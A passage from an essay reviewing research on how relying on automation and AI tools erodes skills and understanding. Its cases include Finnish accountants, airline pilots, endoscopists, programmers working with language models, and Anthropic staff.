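By the middle of 2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving. The team leader called those times "excruciating". One accountant who had mostly done basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and she disliked the change. But a manager quoted in the 2018 paper also saw a benefit, because staff who understood the calculations would be able to tell when a program had got one wrong.

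The firm remained open to automation. The accountants had pleaded for fixed-asset functions in the new system, and the company later tried to add some. It also began to expect team members to solve problems among themselves before going to the team leader.

### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Arnold and Sutton had predicted something like this in 1998 with their theory of technology dominance, which covers software that helps professionals make judgements, such as an auditor assessing a company's accounts. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarize the theory, users are likely to rely heavily on such software when the task is complex, they know the software well, and its approach seems to fit their own way of thinking. All three conditions held at AccComp.

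The theory predicts that, over the long run, even experienced professionals lose expertise because the software takes over the detailed work they learned from. It also predicts that long and widespread use of such software will slow the growth of knowledge in the whole field. If few people in a profession work through difficult cases, there may not be many left who can improve its methods or the software.

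The evidence for the theory is mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who had used such software for a long time knew less about both the facts of their field and how to carry out procedures. But they also cite a study of company-wide planning systems that found no loss of skill, and another in which employees came to know less about the task and more about the system. Knowing the system instead of the task is reasonable while the system stays in place. AccComp's accountants had also become good at using their program, but much of that skill was of little use once the program was gone.

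### Skills that people can afford to lose

Many skills can be lost without harm. Few people need neat handwriting now that they type, and drivers of automatic cars can forget how to change gear. Maintaining such skills takes time that staff could spend learning something more useful. An accountant who no longer copies invoices into a ledger by hand has probably lost no skill that her clients would pay for.

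The loss becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for their clients' fixed-asset records throughout the seven years, even though software had taken over the work. In Finland, errors in tax reporting can lead to a higher tax bill for the company and, in extreme cases, a prison sentence for the accountant.

Accountability is a better test than whether anyone still uses the skill, because nobody at AccComp had been using it. Under this test, an organization can either maintain the skill or give the responsibility to someone who has it, as a small business does when it hires an accountant. It should not leave the responsibility with staff who can only pass on what the machine produced.

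It is hard to tell which skills are redundant. Penttinen told Athow that a skill which seems redundant today may be needed again after a change in technology, strategy or the law. He also questioned the common argument that automation frees people for higher-level thinking, because he thinks people often get their insights from dealing with tedious details. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues admitted in 2018 that they did not know how valuable the relearned skills would be if accounting was heading towards more automation anyway.

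Many skills are partly obsolete. If a model can search all the old files in the hypothetical licensing office, an officer no longer needs to be quick at finding them, but she still needs to know what they should contain so that she can notice when the search has missed something.

### Pilots who could fly but lost track of the flight

Testing people with the automation switched off measures lost skill more directly than interviews, which cannot show how much has been lost. NASA can do this with airline pilots in a flight simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

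The researchers first had the 16 pilots fly with different amounts of automation. Only two said that they even sometimes practised with all of it off, yet the group could still control the aircraft by hand and read the instruments reasonably well, though they were a little rusty. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, for instance, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 6% in the other. Most other differences were small.

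Next, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally guides the aircraft along its route. None of them had been practising this. They remembered how to operate the equipment, and 15 of the 16 reached the beacon without trouble. Then they began to lose track of the flight:

- Four did not set the correct course for the final approach.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing.
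- Three descended below the minimum safe altitude.
- Six failed to fly the published heading afterwards.

Only one pilot got through the whole exercise without any of the errors that the researchers recorded.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. When the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, all but one of the pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling readings in their regular training did no better.

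Steve Casner explained the difference to Inside Science. With all the automation switched off, pilots have to keep track of where they are and where they should be going, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". A 1971 study had found a similar pattern in pilots who did not fly for four months. Their hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated.

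About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but some people may simply be more easily distracted, with or without automation.

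The researchers also had no earlier results for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure a decline. A real co-pilot would point out mistakes, but the one in the study was told not to. Still, the same 16 pilots did well at one unpractised skill and badly at another, which is hard to explain by the choice of pilots.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

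In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had used such a system performed without it.

Researchers studied records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence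 interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI might partly explain it. Three months is a short time for specialists to forget how to recognize an adenoma, so if AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely that they had become less attentive, as the researchers also suspect.

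There are good reasons to doubt that AI was the cause, or the only one. The study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the result. Workload was one such change. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres with room for more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations when they did use AI, which was below the original rate, although the difference was not statistically significant. Eroded skills could explain the lower rate, but so could busier clinics or a different mix of patients.

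The harm to patients is uncertain as well. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found about as many cancers as before. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest drops, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre España. A critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skills in this way.

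A larger study has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because the Norwegian registry does not depend on laboratory results.

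| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced doctors, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After they stopped using it, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting point, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as in Poland if the two measures are comparable. They may not be, because the Norwegian measure leaves out small adenomas, which are easier to miss. The Norwegian doctors may also have readjusted, since they had stopped using AI, while the Polish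 doctors were switching between days with and without it.

The title of a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues describes the study's finding as *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Together, the studies make lasting skill loss among experienced endoscopists look less likely than the Polish result alone did.

### What carries over to language models

AccComp is the closest precedent for an office that delegates work to a language model. The product was a document, the staff were responsible for it, and they stopped checking it because it had always been right. This could happen with any tool that is reliable enough. Language models make more varied mistakes than the tax software did, which may keep people alert for a while, but complacency should become a greater danger as the models improve. Joona Ruissalo, another of the AccComp researchers, described to Athow how staff might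 reuse a prompt that has long worked well and stop examining the results. Then the vendor replaces the model, and the prompt no longer works.

The firm's recovery is a less reliable guide because its accountants could reconstruct fixed formulas from old reports, whereas a language model's recommendation does not follow from a formula that anyone could copy into a spreadsheet. However, a model can answer questions and explain tax law at any hour, which would have helped the accountants greatly. An office that loses one model can also usually switch to another, so a sudden return to manual work is less likely. Staff may more often discover what they have lost when a client asks them to justify a decision.

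Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators and Casner's pilots, most office staff do not have to act quickly. A licensing officer who is unsure about an application can stop and read the file again. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. But her account of how unused knowledge fades does not depend on speed, and analysis and drafting consist almost entirely of the kind of thinking the pilots found difficult.

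The endoscopy results are probably the least relevant to office work. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is very different from weighing evidence or writing a report, so neither the drop in Poland nor the lack of one in Norway can predict what will happen to analysts. The method of testing people after taking the tool away is more useful than the numbers, and some experiments with language models also use it.

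Almost everyone in these studies had learned the work before it was automated, so the studies offer little evidence on Bainbridge's worry about later generations. The main exception, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. But an AI system that marks a polyp on the screen immediately shows the trainee what she has overlooked, while a junior analyst who receives a finished draft gets no such correction unless she has first tried to write it herself.

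## How well people understand work that a model did for them

A licensing officer who writes a report remembers reasoning that the report leaves out. Suppose she recommends that a bar close at one in the morning instead of two. She may first have considered midnight and rejected it because the bar next door closes at one and the customers would move there. The report gives only her recommendation and two or three reasons for it. If the owner appeals, it will help her to remember the options she rejected and the argument that failed in her second draft.

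If a model writes the report, the officer can read the report's reasons, but she hasn't had to find them herself. Several groups of researchers have recently tested how much difference this makes. Most of them studied computer programs, because answers about a program are fairly easy to check. An influential account of what authors know about their own work also comes from programming.

### The theory behind a program

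The Danish computer scientist Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main purpose of programming is for programmers to build up a certain kind of knowledge, and that the documentation is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things:

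- She can say which part of the program deals with which part of the world.
- She can say why each part is the way it is.
- When somebody wants the program to do something new, she can see how the request resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

Naur based this partly on the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group received the full source code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first group. Even so, it several times proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. That structure could already do what was needed, and the notes discussed this at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers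 later took over without the first group's help, and after about ten years of changes, the original structure was still visible but had become useless.

This account comes from one programmer and covers a few cases, with no comparison group. But missing records cannot explain what happened, because the second group had good records and strong reasons to read them.

He also held that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation alone. This is probably too strong as a general rule about lost know-how. The Fogbank engineers and the Finnish accountants both recovered a lost process, although they had more to work with than documents.

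Another part of his argument is dated. He thought no set of rules could capture the resemblance between a new request and an old solution, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces. Models can now learn such patterns from examples, so the argument no longer shows that only a person could make a good change. It still helps explain why reading the documents may not be enough for the people responsible for the work.

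### Policy papers, contracts and forecasts

Naur applied the idea beyond software and thought people build theories even when they plan how to arrange furniture. An office expects the same three abilities from the author of a document, but the consequences of lacking them vary.

A policy paper is probably the closest to a program. If a councillor asks whether small venues could be exempt from a new noise rule, the author may remember trying this and finding that small venues caused most of the complaints. Someone who had only read the paper would have to redo the analysis, or might agree to the exemption.

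The third ability matters most for contracts, because a negotiator who agrees to delete a clause needs to know which other clauses depended on it. However, a contract's words bind the parties whatever the drafter intended, and many clauses are standard ones whose purpose any lawyer in the field knows. The office can therefore hire someone who already has part of the theory.

People can check a forecast against events without knowing how it was produced, but they need that knowledge when circumstances change. If a forecast of next year's licence income assumed that a new tram line would open in March, and the line is late, someone has to know about the assumption and how much of the forecast depended on it. A well-made spreadsheet will show this, but a paragraph of confident prose may not.

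Programs also differ from most office documents because people keep changing them for years. Many memos serve one meeting and are never opened again, so little is lost if nobody can explain them afterwards. The argument matters most for documents that an organization has to amend, defend or build on. Applying the argument to such documents rests on reasoning, since the tests described below hardly cover them.

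### Debt in the code, the team and the records

Software engineers have long used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that code written in a hurry creates later. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) adds cognitive debt and intent debt, which can build up even when the code is good.

| Kind of debt | What is wrong | A similar problem in the licensing office |
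|---|---|---|
| Technical | The code is hard to change | The policy manual has grown by patches and contradicts itself |
| Cognitive | The team no longer shares an adequate understanding of the system | The manual is clear, but no one can say how its noise rules fit together |
| Intent | Nobody recorded the goals, limits and reasons | No file explains why rooftop bars need a second site visit |

Storey taught a course in which student teams built software products. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make progress because simple changes kept breaking things elsewhere. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey asked further, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

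Each kind of debt can make the others worse. Newcomers can't understand a system well if nobody recorded its purpose. People who don't understand a system tend to make bad changes to it, and they can't write down reasons they don't know. AI may reduce technical debt, since models can tidy code and write tests, but models can also produce code faster than a team can learn how it works. Intent debt may be the hardest of the three to repair later, because a team can still clean up its code next year but may no longer be able to find out why somebody made a decision.

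A team could ask a model to explain the system, but Storey warns that such explanations may create only the appearance of understanding, much as the built-in explanations reassured the Finnish accountants. She also cites Shaw and Nave, who use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They found that this makes people more confident even when the AI is wrong.

The student team is a single anecdote, and the article proposes a way to think about software rather than measuring anything. The experiments that follow mostly test individuals, so they measure a team's understanding only indirectly.

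### Searching for planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between writing something and having a model write it. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. There were three small programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant did one task alone, did another with a language model in a chat window, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them without help. Until then, the participants had not been told that the study was about understanding.

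| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants found about 11% more errors, in about 20% less time, in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with the model. They still did much better with the model-assisted code than with code they had never seen, evidently because they had learned something from writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them together.

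Memory explained some of the difference. Participants said they had spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the model's code. People can remember a line without understanding it, but an officer who remembers what she wrote will also notice sooner when somebody has changed it.

With the model, participants finished the programming in 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with nearly 25 without it. But they then took 30 seconds longer to look for errors and missed more of them, and a single missed error can cause far more than ten minutes of extra work. Each task required only one short piece of code, and several participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

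People had some idea of how well they understood the code. Before searching for errors, 12 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood their own code better than the model's, 3 said the opposite, and 18 rated both the same. Higher ratings were associated with finding errors faster. This suggests that people can notice gaps in their understanding, at least when asked directly about work they have just finished.

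### Learning a new tool with help

Delegation may matter more when a person is also supposed to learn from the work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

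The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is substantial after about half an hour of work. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

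Shen and Tamkin suspect that much of the gap arose because developers without AI ran into more errors. The typical developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Fixing some of these errors required understanding the same ideas about the library that the quiz tested. In the error-finding experiment, five participants similarly believed that they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made themselves.

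If people learn so much from errors, office staff may be at a disadvantage compared with programmers. A faulty program often stops and displays a message, whereas an error in a licensing report can go unnoticed until a colleague, an applicant or a court objects to it. That may be months later, and the officer may not hear about the objection at all.

### When an agent writes all the code

The assistant in that experiment answered questions in a chat, whereas coding agents edit a person's files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent, and the rest had a chatbot that could supply only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. No group worked without AI.

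Students with the agent produced more accurate pages and finished sooner. They then answered questions about their own code, mostly without being able to look at it.

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part of the code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

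Anyone could get half of the snippet questions right by guessing, so the agent users hardly recognized their own code. Yet they predicted the effect of a change as well as the chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their page behaves without learning the code. The second explanation would reassure managers, who often need to know what a procedure does but seldom need to remember its wording. But the agent users also did worse on questions about what each part was for, which is harder to dismiss as a failure to remember details.

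In a final task, all the students had to add features to their pages using only the limited chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent users started with better code but understood it less, and in the researchers' analysis these two effects roughly cancelled out. The same might happen in an organization for a while, with good drafts making up for what staff don't know about them.

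The agent also hid differences in skill. Among chatbot users, students with more background knowledge built better pages. Nearly all agent users built good pages, but those with less background knowledge understood their pages less well. A supervisor who saw only the finished pages could not have told which students could explain them, and the head of a licensing office who reads only finished reports has the same problem.

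### Two studies with no clear average difference

Two smaller studies used existing web applications, where people had to understand how code in many files worked together. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added one feature to an application without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They passed an average of 7.2 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

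Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of understanding from using Copilot. Everyone also used Copilot second, after half an hour's work on the same application, which should have raised their scores and could have hidden a loss. It is more certain that they got much more done with Copilot without any measurable gain in understanding. This suggests that the number of tests passed is no longer a reasonable sign that somebody knows the application.

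In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add a registration page to an online shop. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use only the web. All of them then added a similar login page with no outside help. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, the two groups did not differ much on average in what they understood.

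The average combines three types of developer, which Alakmeh and colleagues identified from the behaviour of the same 21 people. The first type understood the application and planned and made the changes themselves. The second also understood it and made their own plan, but relied on AI to carry it out. The third did well with AI, struggled without it and could not explain what they had built. Because the types are based on this group, they describe it well but may not fit another.

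### Essays and office work

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. They report that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered less of what they had written. In the last session, people who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they wrote without it.

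The final result has attracted attention because it suggests a lasting effect, but it is the weakest. Only 18 of the 54 people took part in that session, and the comparison is between those who had used ChatGPT before and those who had not. With so few writers in each group, two or three who were bored could change the result. Those who came back may also have differed from those who didn't. The brain recordings are hard to interpret. People would be expected to show less brain activity while a machine writes their essay, and their poor memory for the text is more relevant than that activity to whether they could defend the essay a week later.

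Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed office and professional workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, and the workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin caution that such surveys may not capture cause and effect. People may use AI for tasks they already thought needed little effort. They could also put in less effort without understanding less, for instance if they no longer have to search for files.

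Two other studies that Shen and Tamkin cite measured people's performance instead of asking them about it. Wu and colleagues had people write short workplace texts, such as a performance review or a welcoming email. AI improved the texts, but the improvement disappeared when people wrote the next ones alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same with consultants who had no technical training and used AI for data analysis. They compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". People in both studies failed to learn from the AI's help, but this isn't evidence that they became worse at the work.

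No study described here asked people to defend a policy recommendation or amend a contract that a model had written. For now, conclusions about such documents have to be inferred from studies of programming.

### Asking, checking and handing over

Understanding often differed more between people who used AI in different ways than it did, on average, between people with and without AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers in the AI group and sorted most of the developers into six patterns of AI use.

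| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
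| Had it find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the top three rows scored about as well as the group without AI, and most of them were not much slower than those who handed everything over. The two highest scorers also had the assistant write their code, and differed from those who handed everything over mainly in asking about the code afterwards. Developers who retyped the assistant's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it, despite the extra effort.

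Other experiments had broadly similar results. In the Copilot study, students with higher comprehension scores returned 4.7 times as often as the others to code they had just written. Lower-scoring students spent nearly three times as large a share of their time reading Copilot's responses. In the planted-error experiment, people took longer to find the errors when more of their final code came from the model, and longer still if they had also pasted much of the task description into their prompts.

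An officer could do the equivalent with a drafted report by asking why it recommends one o'clock rather than midnight, and then opening the two old files it relies on. She would be doing part of the analysis herself, starting from the draft.

None of these comparisons shows that questioning and checking cause better understanding. The researchers assigned the tools but let people choose how to use them, so curious or capable people may both ask more questions and score higher on tests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and practice habits, makes this point about the Trio experiment, treating the average effect of having AI as causal and the differences between patterns of use as only descriptive. The groups were also tiny, with two people in the highest-scoring one.

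The results for students who used the coding agent are another reason for caution. Those who accepted its edits file by file scored 78% on questions about their code, and those who let edits through automatically scored 62%. But the careful reviewers also had more background knowledge, and even they scored below the chatbot users' average. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored only 64%, lower than those who used any other kind of prompt. They may have asked because they were already lost. Another possible reason is that a request such as "explain the whole project" produces a long answer that people skim, whereas a specific question makes them think.

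An older memory experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues comes closer to testing a cause. As Oertel and colleagues describe it, people who let an external aid hold information did better on the task at hand but worse on a surprise memory test. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers warned people about the test and still made them use the aid. The aid was not a language model, and remembering information is simpler than understanding an analysis. Still, the result suggests that people can learn while relying on a tool if they expect to need the knowledge.

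This affects how far the programming results apply to offices. Most of the students who used the coding agent did not expect to extend their code, and the people who searched for planted errors did not know beforehand that they would have to. Both groups resemble an officer handling a routine renewal that she never expects to see again. An officer who knows that she will defend a report at an appeal will probably read the model's draft much more carefully. Organizations can influence what staff expect to be asked, but it is a separate question whether that or other working habits would preserve understanding at a reasonable cost.

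### One session and one person at a time

Each of these programming experiments tested people within a few hours of the work. None retested them a month later to see whether those who had written their own code still understood it better. The gap could shrink as everyone forgets the details, or widen as people build new work on code they never understood. The participants also had little at stake, since most were students or paid volunteers who would never have to maintain what they had made.

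The models were weaker than those many offices now use. The developers learning Trio and the students working on the online shop had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The search for planted errors used a small model running on the researchers' own machine. When given only the description, that model got the grading task wrong in all ten trial attempts, so participants had to notice the problem and correct it, and they learned something about the code by doing so.

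A better model would remove many of those lessons, and an agent also removes the need to write questions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a greater loss than they measured. Oertel and colleagues think stronger models might produce code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand. Better explanations could also help people who read them. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

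Results for individuals are also a poor measure of what a team understands. Storey notes that nobody has to understand a whole system as long as the team together understands enough of it. Suppose five officers each understand half of the licensing policy. If what each officer knows is independent of what the others know, the chance that nobody understands a given rule is one in 32, or about 3%. If all five delegated the same difficult half to a model, nobody understands that half. Each officer would score 50% on a test in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to test members of a working team on the same material and compare their gaps, preferably over several years.

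## What teams that rely heavily on AI report

No published study appears to have tested a working team in this way. The evidence on teams is mostly people's accounts of their own work, with some records of what they do. Nearly all of it comes from software development, where people began using AI agents early.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The fullest account comes from Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December, describes how the company's own engineers and researchers were using them. Anthropic surveyed 132 of these employees in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff working with its coding agent, Claude Code, from February and August of that year.

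On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. For the rest, they usually went back and forth with Claude and checked what it produced.

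Many employees described work they could not have done before. One engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface, which surprised the company's designers. Another said testing ideas more quickly had sped up learning in some areas.

Others worried that their deeper skills were fading. One explained that people who track down a difficult fault by hand read a lot of unrelated documentation and code, and so learn how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so they learn much less this way. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could then recall the details in conversations with teammates, but now had to ask AI. Those teammates had also lost a colleague who knew the answers.

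Staff disagreed about how much this mattered. One was certain their skills were declining, but thought they could recover them and no longer needed them. Another objected that talk of getting rusty assumes programming will one day go back to how it was. A senior engineer said people early in their careers would have to work deliberately to keep improving. Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay in practice. One worried most about being unable to supervise Claude safely.

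Claude had also become the first place employees took questions they once asked colleagues. One employee was asking far more questions than before, and 80% to 90% of them went to Claude. Because the total had risen, colleagues may still have been getting about as many questions from this employee as before. But another employee said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how their team worked together.

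### Self-reports and newer models

The 132 people surveyed may not be typical even of Anthropic. Just over half answered an open invitation on the company's internal messaging system, and the rest were among 207 people contacted directly, of whom 31% replied. The interviews were with the first 53 people who responded. On the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, people first gave their names and then described how they had worked 12 months earlier. Employees who put their names to opinions of their employer's product may be too positive about it, and the company has an interest in showing that it works. Both might have inflated the productivity figures, but they don't easily explain the complaints about mentoring and skills.

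Anthropic did not test anyone's skills or count how often colleagues asked each other questions. It cites a study by METR, an AI research organization, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. People who misjudge how fast they work may also overestimate or underestimate how much they have forgotten.

The transcripts are firmer evidence, although they only cover how people used the agent. Between February and August 2025, the number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Design and planning grew from 1% of use to almost 10%. Interviewees generally said they kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, but many said the division between what they kept and what they delegated kept changing as the models improved.

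Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. It had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's products and systems. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the newest model as without AI. One employee had not written any code for about five months.

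These figures measure output, and there are no comparable figures for skills or mentoring. Two employees' comments bear on institutional memory. One said work used to run on a "gift economy" of small favours, such as helping a colleague run a script, that each created a little mutual awareness. This employee found Claude faster but saw every request to it as a lost chance to work with somebody. The other said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose both comments from internal discussions, so they do not show how common such feelings are.

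### Cognitive debt in developers' own words

Developers elsewhere have written about similar problems on blogs and company websites. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 such sources, most of them articles by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. Storey, who proposed the distinction between cognitive and intent debt, is a co-author.

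By these accounts, teams tend not to notice cognitive debt until someone has to change the software or fix a failure. Until then, the code works and passes its tests. Developers then find that they can't explain code they approved, or they start to avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. Teams sometimes blame messy code for these problems, as Storey's students did.

As in Storey's account, the most obvious cause is how fast agents write code. The volume also affects code review, in which one developer reads another's changes before they go into the product. Colleagues used to learn about each other's work through reviews, but with so much to check, reviews have become more like inspections of a machine's output. Deadlines add to the pressure to accept code without studying it. Often nobody records the reasons for a decision. One writer pointed out that when a senior engineer leaves,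 some of what they understood survives in notes, messages and other people's memories, whereas the knowledge in an AI session is lost when the session ends.

The writers describe problems that mainly affect later work. Newcomers take longer to settle in because their colleagues can't explain past decisions, and difficult work piles up with the few people who still understand the system. As an illustration, one writer contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who knew the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody did. There are no reliable estimates of how large any of these problems are.

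Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately did not count how often each complaint came up. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so the search was likely to find people who had noticed a problem and miss teams that had none. The sources are not fully independent of one another, since one contains a sentence that also appears word for word in Anthropic's staff study. Some writers doubted that AI was the root cause and thought it amplified bad habits developers already had.

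How the debt builds up was one topic of a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software design conference in Germany in July 2026. Drawing on it, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, propose three mechanisms:

- People accept a plausible suggestion without understanding the reasons for it, because a mistake would do little damage.
- They do think about the suggestion, but too briefly to remember it later.
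- The agent asks for permission so often that they approve without reading, as many people do with cookie notices on websites.

The second mechanism could affect conscientious staff too. The head of the licensing office might read a recommendation carefully, agree with it for good reasons and still not remember those reasons at an appeal six months later.

Some participants kept certain tasks away from AI to preserve their skills, while others saw no point in doing what a machine could do. One argued that people could still be responsible for a component without knowing how it worked inside, provided that it was well contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. Another pointed out that an architect who accepts a workable solution from AI without looking into the subject may never find out that there were better ones, a loss that would never show up as an error.

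The discussion is weak evidence about heavy users. Of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 were academics and only six used AI every day. Two larger roundtables of researchers and practitioners raised the same concern. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) describes it as software that keeps working while the organization gradually loses the knowledge it needs to change, audit or extend it. But agreement among experts does not show that anyone has measured the problem.

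### Do colleagues ask each other less?

Researchers have measured changes in collaboration more directly than changes in understanding. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used the introduction of GitHub Copilot as a natural experiment to study developers' activity on GitHub, a website where people build software together. According to MIT Sloan, developers with Copilot did 12.4% more coding and 24.9% less project management, and their collaboration with peers fell by nearly 80%.

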